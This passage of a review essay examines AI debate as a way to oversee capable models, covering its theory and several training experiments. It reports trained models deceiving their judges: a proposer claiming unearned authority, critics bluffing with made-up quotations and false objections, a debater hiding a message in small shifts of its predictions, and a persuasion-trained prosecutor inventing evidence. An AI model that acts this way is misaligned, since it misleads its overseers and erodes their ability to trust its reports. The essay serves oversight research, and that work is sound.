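An obfuscated argument can't win this game. Every step is simple enough for a person to judge, and Bob can predict those judgments, so he goes through the steps one by one until he reaches the false one. The method is called "doubly efficient" because the honest debater can win with only slightly more computation than it takes to solve the problem, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power, and the judge's work doesn't grow with the length of the argument.

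People often disagree, so in a more realistic version Alice predicts probabilities. Suppose she is reviewing the research on whether caffeine helps students learn, and she leaves out a study because she thinks 75% of people would see a clear flaw in it. If Bob objects, the judge asks human raters, and Alice wins if the share who see the flaw is close to 75%. Small errors in many predictions could add up, so the guarantee depends on a number K. If every prediction is off by at most one percentage point, the probability of the final answer can shift by at most K points. The number of ratings the judge needs grows with K². Even when K is 1, the constants in the published rules come to about 20 million ratings of the disputed step, though a practical version would presumably use far fewer.

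The bigger problem is the length of Alice's argument. The blog post *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that an AI may solve a problem quickly with shortcuts it learned in training, while an argument that people could check might be as long as the training data. Suppose Alice's reasoning takes 10,000 steps, and a person would need another 10,000 steps to check each of them. The full argument then has 100 million steps.

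Alice could instead write only her own 10,000 steps, let Bob choose one, and expand it into 10,000 steps that a person can check. She would write 20,000 steps instead of 100 million. But Bob must choose among steps that people can't judge directly, and Alice can make some of them too hard for either debater to judge. If one of those is false, Bob has to guess which, as in the physics debates. Doubly-efficient debate therefore avoids obfuscated arguments only by giving up the branching that let debaters skip most of a long argument.

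### Asking for probabilities instead of flaws

In 2025, the same three researchers brought back the branching with prover-estimator debate, which they introduced in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*. Alice is the prover and Bob is the estimator. Bob no longer has to find the false step. He only has to say how likely each step is to be true, and Alice has to find a mistake in his numbers. The debate goes as follows:

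1. Alice answers a yes-or-no question, and Bob gives a probability that the answer is yes.
2. Alice says whether Bob's probability is too high, too low or about right.
3. Alice splits the claim into a few subclaims whose truth or falsity would settle it.
4. Bob gives a probability for every combination of true and false subclaims.
5. A computer draws one combination at random, using Bob's probabilities, and works out what it implies about the claim. Alice gains if the result differs from Bob's earlier estimate in the direction she named, and loses if it differs in the other direction. Bob's score is the reverse of hers.
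6. Alice picks one subclaim, and they repeat steps 2 to 5 for it.
7. When they reach a subclaim simple enough for a person, the judge's answer replaces the random draw.

Alice also earns a small reward at the start if her answer matches a random draw from Bob's first estimate. The stakes rise with each round and are highest when the judge answers.

Step 5 penalizes Bob for being inconsistent. If he says a claim is probably false but rates its subclaims as so likely that they imply the claim is true, Alice benefits. He can delay the penalty by lying about the subclaims too, but eventually the judge will answer one of them directly.

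The researchers illustrate this with code review. Finding a bug by reading code is hard, but a reviewer can often tell from the code's structure where bugs are likely and ask for tests. If Alice has written a program with a bug that neither of them can find, Bob can give low probabilities to her claims about it, and she can't show that any particular estimate is unreasonable. If the program works, she can supply enough tests to make the evidence strong overall, even though no single test proves much.

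Now suppose that Alice makes an obfuscated argument with ten subclaims that must all be true for her main claim to hold. One is false, and neither debater knows which. Bob says that exactly one is false and that each is equally likely to be the one. This implies that the main claim is false, which matches his earlier answer, so Alice gains nothing from the consistency check. It also gives each subclaim a 90% chance of being true. The one Alice picks is probably true, in which case Bob's estimate is only 10 percentage points too low. If she obfuscates again in the next round, his error shrinks to one point, so she earns almost nothing even though he never found the flaw.

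### Stable and unstable arguments

A dishonest Bob can use the same trick against an honest Alice. Even if all ten of her subclaims are true, Bob can say that exactly one is false and that he doesn't know which. He is wrong by 100 points about the main claim but by only 10 points about each subclaim, so Alice has little to gain by picking any of them.

Alice is much safer if her argument can survive a few mistakes. Suppose she has ten separate pieces of evidence and her conclusion holds as long as any six of them are sound. To deny the conclusion, Bob has to claim that at least five are unsound, so he has to be much more wrong about each piece:

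| | All ten must be true | Any six are enough |
|---|---|---|
| What a dishonest Bob claims | One is false | Five are false |
| His probability for each subclaim | 90% | 50% |
| His error on each subclaim | 10 points | 50 points |
| His error after three rounds like this | 0.1 points | 12.5 points |

Stability measures this difference. Let z be the list of correct answers to the subclaims, and let M be the rule that works out the claim from them. An argument is ρ-stable (ρ is the Greek letter rho) if the following holds for every ε and for every way of drawing a random list z′ in which each answer is wrong with probability at most ε:

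P[M(z′) ≠ M(z)] ≤ ρ × ε

If Bob is off by at most ε on each subclaim, he is off by at most ρ times ε on the claim. The smallest ρ that works is 10 for the argument that needs all ten subclaims and 2 for the one that needs any six. A lower ρ means a more stable argument.

An earlier preprint of the paper used a different definition, based on conditional probabilities, which made its main theorem wrong. Three other researchers found and fixed the error, and the July 2026 version includes the correction.

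The researchers expect ρ to be small when a conclusion rests on many uncertain pieces of evidence, as in empirical science or law. But real arguments often combine such evidence with steps that must all hold. A review's conclusion may hold even if several of its studies are bad, while each study is sound only if its data, design and analysis all are. If two thirds of the studies support the conclusion and a majority is enough, ρ is 4 for the review and 3 for each study, which multiply to 12. If the analysis also depended on a chain of 30 steps, the total would be 360.

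### What the theorems guarantee

The first of the main theorem's two guarantees is completeness. If Alice can correctly answer every subclaim she uses, and her argument is ρ-stable at every level, then she has a strategy that earns at least 1/ρ^(d+1) on average, where d is the number of times the debaters split a claim. This holds no matter how dishonest Bob is or how much computing power he has.

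The second is soundness. Whatever strategy Alice uses, there is a Bob who needs only moderately more computation than she does and who limits her average reward to about

(share of questions she answers correctly) / ρ^(d+1)

plus an error that he can reduce by computing more. This doesn't require stability. So a dishonest Alice can't profit by making her argument unstable, and training should push her toward right answers.

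The main limit, which the researchers acknowledge, is that every manageable argument for some problems may be unstable. Alice will then lose even if she and Bob both know the right answer, because the rules provide no way to distinguish her argument from a false one of the same shape. Barnes had described obfuscation as a problem of completeness, and the researchers accept that problem in order to keep false answers from winning. They hope that most questions either need precise reasoning, such as mathematical proofs, which a program like Lean could check, or rest on noisy evidence, which debate could handle. Christiano's example of a model that translates well but can't justify its translations seems to fit neither group.

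The theorem also proves only that a good enough Bob exists. Its method of constructing him requires the true answers, so a developer can't use it and would have to find him through training. The limit on Bob's computation includes a factor of 2^(3q), where q is the number of subclaims in each round. That factor is 512 for three subclaims and about a billion for ten, so in practice Alice would have to split claims into only a few parts at a time. The rewards are also small. With ten rounds, a developer would need on the order of 1,000 debates to get a useful training signal if ρ is 2, and a million if ρ is 4. The guarantee is an average over many questions, so the judge can still be wrong about any particular one.

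### Simpler rules and a limit on all of them

In October 2026, Li and colleagues, a team that includes four of the six researchers on the revised paper, published rules that work for the same class of questions but don't ask Bob for probabilities:

1. Alice splits the claim into subclaims and says which are true.
2. Bob calculates ρ from the structure of her argument. If it is above an agreed limit, Alice loses immediately.
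3. Otherwise, Bob picks a subclaim at random, favoring those that matter more to the conclusion, and Alice has to defend her answer to it in the same way.
4. After d rounds, the judge checks the last subclaim.

If Alice's original answer is wrong, she must also be wrong about some of the subclaims. Bob's random choice has at least a 1/ρ chance of finding one of these in each round, so he catches her with probability at least 1/ρ^d. He needs to understand how the argument fits together, but not which subclaims are false. With three rounds, his chance in each debate would be 12.5% for the stable argument in the table and 0.1% for the unstable one. To have a 95% chance of catching a lie, he would need 23 debates for the stable argument and about 3,000 for the unstable one.

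These rules have two advantages over prover-estimator debate. Their guarantee covers each individual question, and the honest strategy is best whatever the opponent does, which Li and colleagues expect to make training easier. But Alice still has to be able to answer all her subclaims. People also have to agree on how the subclaims combine, for example that a majority of sound papers is enough to establish a conclusion, and experts in many fields disagree about this.

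Li and colleagues also proved a lower bound on the number of human judgments needed to check the argument reliably. If ρ is at least a certain value at every split, the number is on the order of ρ^d, counting the judgments that Bob predicts for himself. The bound holds even if Bob is honest and the judge can see the whole tree of subclaims. The proof assumes that the only way to learn what people think is to ask them or predict their answers. Some theorems about checking computations avoid this kind of limit by using the computation's code, but the researchers think it is implausible that anyone could do this for human judgment.

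The limit remains even without an opposing debater. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, designed ways for a single AI to prove its answer to a much weaker checker. One of them works when the conclusion would hold even if a small share of the human judgments behind it were wrong. The checker can then test a few judgments at random, on the order of ten if the conclusion would hold with any 10% of them wrong. They cite a proof by Barbara, Chiesa and Guan that no method of this kind works for every problem, because the checker has to check every judgment if the conclusion depends on all of them. They suggest making arguments sturdier by asking several people the same question and taking the majority answer. That would reduce the effect of careless raters, but it wouldn't help with a long argument that contains one false step, because the step would still be false however many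 people looked at it.

The rules used in 2020 were part of the problem because they let a dishonest debater obfuscate even when the honest side had a stable argument. The newer rules fix this in theory. But when every argument for the right answer is long and unstable, the obstacle is the work needed to check one, and changing the rules doesn't remove that obstacle.

### Debaters have to learn what the judge accepts

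These theorems describe the best strategies for debaters who already know how the judge will rule. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (Lechner, Pathak and colleagues, November 2026) studies debaters who have to learn this by debating. In its model, the debaters face a series of questions and learn only who won each debate, never the right answer. The researchers count how many wrong answers the proposer gives along the way.

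They found that rewarding the critic only for winning can fail. No critic can beat a proposer who is right and argues well, so if the critic is judged by its worst case, every strategy is equally good, including giving up. In their example, the debaters repeatedly face the same question, and the proposer chooses between two answers and two arguments. One argument convinces the judge whatever the critic replies. With the other, the verdict depends on the critic's reply. There is a 1 in 4 chance that the proposer starts with the wrong answer and the weaker argument. If the critic lets it win, the proposer has no reason to change and keeps giving the wrong answer. If the critic instead tries to minimize the losses it could have avoided, the proposer gives at most 1.5 wrong answers on average.

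Even with this better goal, competing debaters can do worse than cooperating ones. Lechner and colleagues constructed another case in which competing debaters could be wrong on half the questions, while cooperating debaters would be wrong at most once. They suggest developers explore training debaters to cooperate. But the cooperating debaters in the model are both trying to give correct answers, and a developer without an answer key can't reward that directly. Irving and colleagues rejected shared rewards in 2018 because the debaters might agree on a lie.

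The result about unreliable judges is more worrying. If the best possible learner would make d mistakes with a perfect judge, then for some classes of problems, k wrong verdicts can cause on the order of k × d mistakes. In ordinary learning from labeled examples, k wrong labels would add only about k mistakes, plus a smaller term. This is a worst case and may not describe real training, but a judge with a low error rate could still produce a much less accurate debater than a perfect judge would.

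### True statements can still mislead

All the guarantees so far are about whether the judge's answer is right, but a debate can also change what else the judge believes. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) gives the example of a debate about whether a bridge is unsafe. Alice can prove in several ways that it is. She also wants the judge to think that neglected maintenance caused the damage, so she chooses the evidence that points to neglect. The judge correctly decides that the bridge is unsafe, but may also come to believe that neglect caused the damage, which nobody debated.

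Holland and colleagues tested this idea mathematically on the version of doubly-efficient debate in which Alice predicts probabilities. Suppose she hides a yes-or-no message in her predictions by raising each one slightly for yes or lowering each one slightly for no. Bob objects only when a prediction is clearly wrong, so if the changes are small enough, Alice wins about as often as she would have without them. Each change reveals very little about the message, but the information adds up over the debate.

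When K is 1, the theorem covers changes of less than about 0.04 percentage points, and revealing one yes-or-no fact through changes that small would take on the order of millions of steps in this protocol. Ordinary language gives Alice much more freedom, as the bridge example shows. But the researchers measured how much information the transcript contains, and did not test whether judges notice or believe it.

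They also propose a partial fix that lets Bob object when Alice's predictions have drifted in one direction over many rounds. Checking 100 rounds together can detect a drift about ten times smaller than checking one round. The judge has to do more work, and the fix only covers this strategy, so it wouldn't stop Alice from choosing which true facts to mention.

### What a developer would have to show

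*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* shows where these results would fit in an argument that a real system is safe. The system in the sketch is an AI agent that does research for an AI company in an offline data center. The developer trains it by debate and keeps training it while it works. The argument relies on the following assumptions, among others:

| Assumption | Support for it |
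|---|---|
| Debate gives the same answers as working through the whole argument | The researchers hoped for a proof from prover-estimator debate, which now exists for stable arguments |
| Small errors in the steps don't change the answer (stability) | None: they left the space for evidence blank |
| Step-by-step argument leads to the truth | Theoretical arguments, with known gaps |
| People's answers to the final questions aren't systematically wrong | They propose trial debates to test this |
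| The debaters didn't avoid strategies that would have earned more reward in training | They know of no reliable way to show this |

One gap in the third row is that a debater could use a word in different senses in different subclaims, as in the iceberg debate. Cross-examination prevents this, but prover-estimator debate doesn't. Another gap concerns knowledge that an AI has only from experience, such as which research ideas are promising.

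The researchers say that stability may not be necessary for safety, because prover-estimator debate gives no answer when an argument is unstable. But if that happened often, the developer would have to leave those questions unanswered or supervise them with another method, which the safety argument wouldn't cover. They also acknowledge that asking debaters whether a research paper contains untrue claims might not catch a paper whose claims are true but misleading.

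### What would settle the question

The most useful evidence would be an estimate of how many important questions have stable arguments. Researchers could take questions that experts have already settled, including ones that no program can check, and have AI systems write the best argument they can for each answer as a tree of subclaims. After experts check that each tree represents the argument fairly, researchers could use Li and colleagues' method to calculate ρ for each split. If ρ^d were usually in the tens or hundreds, debate could be practical for most of these questions. If it were usually in the millions, the new rules would reject most of the true arguments along with the false ones.

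A second experiment would have the same debaters argue under the old and new rules, on questions chosen to provoke obfuscated arguments. Researchers would need to report separately how often right and wrong answers win. If the new rules reduced both rates by the same amount, they would only have made the judge more skeptical. The safety case sketch lists as open questions whether instability is a real problem and whether obfuscated arguments appear as predicted.

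If a model failed to find a stable argument, that wouldn't prove that none exists, since a better model might find one. Training could also change the result, because making a prover lose whenever its argument is unstable would push it toward stable ones.

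## Does the advantage survive when debaters are trained to win?

Khan and colleagues found that truth's advantage grew as debaters became more persuasive. But they didn't train their debaters, and training can reinforce tricks that best-of-N sampling would rarely produce.

Several groups have trained debaters. In the most thorough experiment, a model trained by debate became more accurate than one trained against a judge alone, and it stayed accurate as training went on. But the critics learned to raise false objections, and the researchers had to limit the length of critiques to keep the critics from winning almost every time.

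### Early training runs on hidden stories

In 2023, Anthropic trained versions of Claude 2 to debate questions from the QuALITY dataset about stories the judge couldn't see. Each debater wrote one argument without seeing its opponent's, because earlier models had failed to engage with each other over several rounds. Training rewarded the winning argument and penalized the losing one, in proportion to how strongly the judge preferred the winner.

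Later versions of the debater beat earlier ones, but stronger debaters didn't make the judge noticeably more accurate. The researcher who ran the project thought the models of the time were probably too weak to show the effect. Accuracy rose only when Anthropic also trained the judge, using the right answers to a separate set of questions:

| Stage of training | Judge who read the debate | Judge who saw only the question and answers |
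|---|---|---|
| Start | 73.1% | 67.2% |
| Middle | 74.7% | 66.0% |
| End | 77.7% | 67.0% |

Reading the debate added about 6 points at the start of training and 11 at the end, so the judge had learned to use the arguments better. But this kind of training needs known answers, so the judge's skill would have to carry over for it to help with questions whose answers nobody can check.

A year later, *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, by Samuel Arnesen, David Rein and Julian Michael, reported a link between stronger debaters and better verdicts. They trained a small open model, Llama 3 8B, on the same kind of question. On each of its turns, the model wrote two versions of its speech, and the debate continued separately from each. Training then pushed the model toward the version that left the judge more confident in the model's side, and pushed harder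 when the difference was larger. If one speech led to 70% confidence and the other to 50%, the model was trained to prefer the first about 80% of the time.

The researchers trained a consultant in a similar way, with no opponent:

| | Debate | Consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| Win rate before this training | 31% | 36% |
| Win rate after | 67% | 50% |
| Change in judge accuracy | +4 points | None detectable |
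| Change in words quoted from the story | +96% | −70% |

(A debater's win rate is against other versions of itself from the same training run. A consultant's is how often the judge believed it. The fall in the consultant's quotations was barely significant.)

The debater learned to quote nearly twice as much text, while the consultant learned mostly to repeat itself, with 98% of the quotations in its second speech already appearing in its first. Arnesen and colleagues also had GPT-4o, which played no part in the training, judge the speeches. GPT-4o ranked the versions of the debater almost exactly as the original judge had, with a correlation of 0.98. The correlation was only 0.51 for the consultant, which suggests that it had partly learned the original judge's quirks.

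Four points is a modest improvement given that the trained debater beat its starting version in 82.5% of debates, a gain of about 270 Elo points. Rebuttals seem to have contributed little, since judges were 77% accurate after debates and 75% accurate after double consultancy, and one-round debates led to equally accurate verdicts. As in Khan and colleagues' experiment, the debaters seem to have won by finding more quotations that the judge could trust.

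*Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization* (2025) reports a similar trend with a method between selection and training. The researchers ran tournaments between debating strategies, then kept and varied the winners. Judges were more accurate when the strategies had higher ratings, though the researchers call this "relatively weak evidence" about what perfect debaters would do.

The experiments with Claude 2 and Llama assigned each debater an answer to defend, so they couldn't measure proposer accuracy.

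### Selecting answers and critiques together

Arcadia Alignment looked at proposer accuracy using best-of-N sampling on both sides of the debate. The debaters were copies of Claude Sonnet 4.6, with weaker open models as judges. The 28 questions were programming problems, visual logic puzzles and theorems to prove in Lean. For each question:

1. The proposer wrote 50 solutions.
2. The critic wrote 50 critiques of each solution.
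3. In the longer version, the proposer wrote 20 rebuttals to each critique.
4. The judge gave a probability that the solution was right after each exchange.

This took more than 52,000 calls to the debaters and about $500 per question. From the scores, the researchers could calculate what a proposer of any strength would do against a critic of any strength. A strong critic picks the critique that hurts a solution most, and a strong proposer picks the solution that holds up best under criticism.

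Here is an invented example with two programs, three critiques of each, and the judge's probability that the program is right:

| | Correct program | Faulty program |
|---|---|---|
| No critique | 70% | 80% |
| Critique 1 | 65% | 75% |
| Critique 2 | 60% | 60% |
| Critique 3 | 55% | 10% |
| Average of the three | 60% | 48% |

With no critic, the proposer submits the faulty program because the judge prefers it. An average critic is enough to make the correct program the better choice, by 12 points. A critic that always finds its strongest critique widens that lead to 45 points but doesn't change which program the proposer submits.

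Arcadia found much the same. Without a critic, stronger selection raised accuracy by about 20 points on the logic puzzles but lowered it on the programming problems, where the judge was easier to fool. Adding an ordinary critic reduced the proposer's win rate and raised its accuracy on the programming and Lean problems. Letting the critic choose its best critiques made no significant difference overall. Rebuttals raised accuracy on the programming problems and puzzles but lowered it on the Lean proofs, where giving the proposer more time to think worked better than debate.

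A follow-up analysis posted with the results suggests why optimizing the critic did so little. Extra critiques helped a lot when the researchers averaged the judge's scores over all of them, but hardly at all when they used them to find the most damaging one. Averaging reduces the noise in the judge's scores. So the critics may have helped mainly by providing second opinions, and less by trying to win.

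On some questions a stronger critic did help, usually by producing a specific input on which the program failed. One problem asks how many steps a random walker needs, on average, to visit every point on a network of N arms, each M points long, starting from the center. The proposer had guessed a formula that fit the sample answer. A weak critic tried two arms of one point each, got 6, and conceded that the formula gives 6 too. The judge then gave the program a 59% chance of being right. A stronger critic tried the same case and said the answer was 4, so the formula must be wrong. The judge's estimate dropped to 0%.

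The formula is wrong, but the strong critique also miscalculates the answer. The true answer is 5, because it takes one step to reach the first point, one to return to the center, and an average of three more to reach the other point. The judge had to reply with a single word and no working, so it probably hadn't checked the arithmetic. It gave the right verdict after reading a confident but mistaken calculation, and training would have rewarded that critique as much as a correct one.

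The null result on critic optimization is tentative. The estimates get noisier as the researchers select more strongly from a fixed pool, and the researchers say their method can't detect small benefits. The critics also had no hidden reasoning, so they sometimes raised several false objections in front of the judge before finding a real one. And a stronger critic might help only once the proposer has learned to beat an ordinary one.

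### Training a proposer and a critic

In their 2026 study, Kenton and colleagues trained the proposer and the critic at the same time. One model, from the same class as Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, played both roles, with different instructions for each. The judge, the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, stayed unchanged throughout.

The tasks were math problems similar to those in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a contest for high-school students. The judge could solve about 67% of them itself. The model in training started slightly below that and soon overtook the judge. This setup is meant to represent a developer using last year's model to train this year's. The researchers knew the right answers but used them only to measure accuracy, except in one comparison where they rewarded the proposer directly for being right.

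| What determined the reward | Highest accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| The judge, with no critic | 72.6% |
| The judge, after reading a critique | 74.7% |
| The true answers | 77.3% |

Debate recovered about 45% of the gap between training on a judge's opinion and training on the truth. This estimate is rough because it rests on three runs without a critic, four with a critic, and a single run on the true answers. Kenton and colleagues calculate a 99.87% probability that debate's peak was really higher, but acknowledge this is overconfident because they treated repeated attempts at the same problem as independent.

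The change in accuracy after the peak matters more than the 2-point difference. Accuracy fell without a critic but stayed near its highest point with one. A developer with an answer key could stop training at the peak, but one who needs debate has no answer key and wouldn't know when accuracy had peaked.

To track the judge, the researchers used the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which is 1 when every verdict is right, 0 when verdicts have no relation to the truth, and −1 when every verdict is wrong. It is closely related to the truth advantage:

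MCC = truth advantage × √( p(1 − p) / (q(1 − q)) )

Here p is the share of the proposer's answers that are correct, and q is the share that the judge accepts. The judge's MCC fell steadily without a critic but stayed stable for much longer with one.

### What a lone advocate learns

The proposer without a critic learned several ways to win the judge's approval that had nothing to do with mathematics, such as claiming unearned authority. One of these habits appeared in about 90% of its answers by 30% of the way through training, and in nearly all by 60%. The judge also became less careful. Its assessments shrank from around 3,000 words to 500, and it increasingly just repeated the proposer's steps.

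Training models to persuade outside a debate had the same result. In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026) trained small models to act as the prosecutor in cases from the Old Bailey, London's historic criminal court. The prosecutor had a fixed list of evidence and was rewarded for how far it moved the belief of a juror, played by another model, toward conviction.

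After 100 steps of training against an initially skeptical juror, the smaller of the two main models moved the juror's estimate by an average of 86 percentage points, up from 49. It also invented more than six pieces of evidence per case, up from about one. It kept inventing evidence in settings it hadn't been trained on, including persuading someone to view a house.

Logical arguments also tended to persuade the juror, so the models didn't have to invent evidence, but the reward didn't distinguish between the two. The trained models became worse at recognizing their own inventions as false, even when the researchers asked them directly. That would be a problem for debate, which relies on the debaters knowing which claims are true.

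Wei and colleagues reduced the fabrication most by combining instructions about acceptable tactics with a penalty for unacceptable ones. Their method relies on an auditor that can compare each claim with the list of evidence. In a debate, an opponent who had read the same evidence might be able to make the same comparison, but Wei and colleagues didn't test this.

### What the critic learned

The critic in Kenton and colleagues' experiment kept the proposer from developing the same habits but developed some of its own. Early in training it often agreed that a solution was right, and by the end it rarely did. It learned to point out steps that the proposer had skipped, but also to quibble over the wording of the problem, for example by asking whether the numbers should be real or complex.

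The critic's instructions made no difference because the reward was the same. A critic told to confirm correct solutions ended up quibbling with them, just as a critic told to argue against them did.

In a similar test, the researchers told the proposer to give wrong answers. At first it did, sometimes clumsily, but it soon learned in training to ignore the instruction, and its accuracy recovered to about the usual peak. This is encouraging because it suggests that the rewards favor right answers strongly enough to overcome a bad starting point. But the test is mild, since a model that has its own reasons to mislead may be much harder to correct than one that was only told to.

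With no length limit, the critic wrote longer and longer critiques and soon won on almost every problem, because the judge favored longer arguments. The team reports in a post about the experiment that accuracy then collapsed. Limits of 50, 100 or 150 words, with a penalty for going over, prevented this. At 150 words, the critic was more aggressive and occasionally dominated the debate, but the proposer's accuracy held up.

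Kenton and colleagues now think that, with current models and rules, judge hacking is the default result of debate training unless developers restrict the players. But their 150-word limit may keep a critic from explaining a subtle error, the kind a judge most needs help with. A limit that works against this critic may also fail against a more capable one that can mislead in fewer words.

### A weaker judge

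The researchers also weakened the judge by turning off its step-by-step reasoning and limiting its reply to fewer than 50 words. It therefore probably couldn't solve the problems itself and had to rely on the debaters' arguments.

Without a critic, the proposer learned to fool this judge faster. Adding a critic helped, and letting the proposer answer the critic helped more. With the rebuttal, the proposer became nearly as accurate as it had been with the normal judge and no rebuttal. The rebuttal had made no difference with the normal judge, presumably because one critique was enough to keep the verdicts reliable.

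The transcripts are less reassuring than the scores. With the weaker judge, the critic mostly bluffed. It made up quotations from the solution and accused the proposer of misreading the problem, and the judge often believed it. When the proposer could reply, it also became more aggressive, but the judge paid more attention to the mathematics. Kenton and colleagues call this a tentative point in favor of longer debates, though they concede that the debaters' behavior in the later turns was "not what we would have hoped for".

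### Why truth pays for the proposer but not for the critic

Kenton and colleagues compare their results with another team's parallel project, which trained debaters on easier math problems with a much weaker judge. The proposer's accuracy rose during training to somewhere between the levels achieved with the judge alone and with the true answers. But the judge's accuracy fell sharply, because the critic learned to attack every solution harshly and the judge increasingly rejected correct ones. In a longer version of the debate, the critic learned to agree with the proposer at first and then attack it in the final statement, when the proposer could no longer reply. With a stronger judge, the same thing happened more slowly.

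That project reported one run of each method, so its numbers are preliminary. Kenton and colleagues suspect that the problems were too easy for the models, which led the other team to shorten the models' reasoning. The rules may also have mattered, since the critic had the last word and could write longer critiques than theirs. Both projects found that the proposer improved while the critic learned to mislead.

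This happens because the two roles have different choices. The proposer chooses its own answer, so if the judge accepts right answers more often than wrong ones, the proposer earns more by finding the right answer. The critic has to respond to whatever the proposer wrote. Suppose the judge will accept a correct solution 90% of the time if the critic agrees and 70% of the time if the critic makes up an objection. The critic then earns 0.1 for agreeing and 0.3 for the false objection, so it learns to object to everything, even if honest objections to wrong solutions earn much more. Elasky and colleagues didn't train the critic to win in their experiments, so it could agree with a correct answer without being penalized.

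The judge's errors can therefore change direction. A proposer with no critic teaches itself to get wrong answers accepted. A critic that is too strong gets right answers rejected. Here is an invented example in which the proposer has written 70 correct solutions and 30 wrong ones:

| | Correct ones accepted | Wrong ones accepted | Judge accuracy | Truth advantage | MCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
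| Before training | 63 of 70 | 12 of 30 | 81% | 50 points | 0.53 |
| The proposer fools the judge | 70 of 70 | 27 of 30 | 73% | 10 points | 0.27 |
| The critic fools the judge | 21 of 70 | 3 of 30 | 48% | 20 points | 0.21 |

In the last row the judge does worse than a coin flip. But a correct solution is still three times as likely to be accepted as a wrong one, so the proposer has more reason to get the answer right than in the middle row, where almost everything is accepted. Proposer accuracy can therefore rise while the judge gets worse. If the critic wins every time, though, right and wrong answers earn the same reward and the proposer learns nothing useful. This may have happened when Kenton and colleagues removed the word limit.

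Judge accuracy and the MCC would both make the last row look like the worst outcome, so researchers should also report how often the judge accepts right answers and how often it accepts wrong ones.

### Does it matter if the critic lies?

Kenton and colleagues argue that a critic's false objections mostly don't matter, because users will see only the proposer's first answer. They compare the critic to a highly motivated defense attorney, who should look for every weakness in the other side's case whatever the truth is. On this view, false objections are acceptable as long as the proposer ends up giving right answers, and a harsh critic forces the proposer to write more convincing solutions.

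The first of two problems with this is that the judge can't learn much from a critic that always objects. If the judge has to work out for itself which objections are real, the debate helps it less, and this gets worse as the debaters become more capable than the judge. The team acknowledges that a lot of what its critic wrote was "silly, surface level attempts to convince the judge".

The second is that the proposer and the critic were the same model. Training a model to make false objections in one role might make it more willing to mislead people in others. Wei and colleagues found that a model's fabrication in a courtroom setting carried over to selling a house, although that model had no opponent. Kenton and colleagues list the effect of debate training on deception and similar behavior as future work. Using a separate copy of the model as the critic might prevent any spillover, but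 would double the memory required.

Rewarding the critic only for honest objections would avoid both problems if anyone could tell which ones were honest. To see how hard this is, the researchers trained critics with access to the right answers against a fixed proposer. A critic rewarded for labeling solutions correctly learned to do it well, but one rewarded for convincing the judge of the correct verdict improved only slowly. So the model could recognize correct solutions but struggled to persuade the judge. The researchers think the judge may have been too inconsistent for the critic to learn from, or too reluctant to change its verdict.

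This result matters for debate's central claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie. If the claim is true, a critic that knows a solution is wrong should learn to show this fairly easily. In this experiment it was hard to learn, even on math problems with definite answers.

### Do the selection results predict the training results?

The two methods agree in some ways. With both, a proposer working against a judge alone can become more convincing and less accurate, and adding a critic helps. An extra round helps in some settings but not in others with both methods.

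The two studies disagree about whether the critic needs to improve. Arcadia found that an ordinary critic was about as good as an optimized one. Kenton and colleagues found in preliminary runs that training against a fixed critic was no better than having no critic, and concluded that the critic has to learn alongside the proposer. One possible explanation is that a proposer choosing among 50 solutions doesn't have time to learn a fixed critic's weaknesses, while a proposer in training does. But the fixed critics in those runs were existing models rather than copies of the one in training, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of training the critic.

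Arcadia hopes that best-of-N selection at least predicts the direction of training's effects. Earlier research on training against a single judge found that accuracy changes with win rate in much the same way under both methods, with training going further along the same curve. If that holds for debate, a proposer whose accuracy falls as its win rate rises under best-of-N will probably lose accuracy in training too. Arcadia says the comparison is less straightforward with two players.

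In a smaller experiment, Kenton and colleagues repeated the training with only 20% of the problems. When they rewarded the model for true answers, it did much better on the problems it had trained on than on new ones. The gap was smaller when they used a judge instead. They conclude that learning to convince a judge carries over to new problems more easily than learning mathematics does. A model can exploit the same error in the judge on every problem, while a piece of mathematics is useful only for some. Best-of-N selection can't show this, because it works on one problem at a time.

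Training can also fail because the debaters learn little from it. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) tried to train language models with prover-estimator debate, the method designed to defeat obfuscated arguments. The prover hardly changed during training, and the estimator's probabilities didn't reliably improve. They blame a mismatch between the rewards the theory prescribes and what a model can learn from them.

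The models were tiny, mostly with about one billion parameters, and the prover's claims often had little to do with the claim they were supposed to support. Models that can't break down an argument can't be used to test rules for doing so. The experiment shows that the best strategy in theory is useful only if training can find it, but it gives little evidence about whether training larger models would find it.

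### What would settle the question

All the training experiments described here used tasks with an answer key, because the researchers needed to know when the judge was wrong. Math problems also give truth an unusual advantage, since a judge can check a calculation and may be able to solve the problem itself. On a question such as whether a research plan is sensible, the judge may have nothing as definite to check, and Kenton and colleagues expect persuasive but wrong arguments to be much harder to spot.

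The most useful next experiment would be to train debaters on such a task. Kenton and colleagues suggest using a much stronger AI model as a stand-in for the truth, while training smaller debaters against a smaller judge. This would be fairly cheap, but the strong model might make the same mistakes as the weak judge. If both score confident writing higher, for example, training would seem to improve the answers when it had only made them sound more confident. Human experts would have to check a sample of answers from several points in training, without knowing which point each came from.

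Comparing a critic that learns with one that doesn't would also help, if both start from the same model and use the same computing power. Kenton and colleagues' results suggest that the learning critic should do better over a long run, while Arcadia's suggest that learning might not matter. Several runs of each would show whether the difference is larger than the variation between runs. Repeating the comparison with longer critiques and a wider gap between judge and debaters would show whether debate works only when critiques are short and the gap is small.

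Early results on harder-to-check tasks aren't encouraging, although they don't involve training. *Detecting Research Sabotage with Debate & Slopvestigators* (Yudelson, Oza and colleagues, 2026) tested whether debate helps a judge notice subtle sabotage in AI research, and found little or no benefit over a judge working alone. A test without training could miss the benefit, though, because Kenton and colleagues found most of it late in training, when the judge without a critic had begun to fail.

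## Can human judges be swayed against the true side?

The judges in the training experiments were AI models, and the debaters learned to fool them with long critiques and false objections. People may be harder to fool, since Khan and colleagues found human judges more accurate than models in every format they tested. But people also make predictable errors, and may side with whoever sounds more expert or agrees with them. If a debater arguing the false side can exploit such an error and the honest opponent can't correct it, judges will reach worse verdicts as debaters improve.

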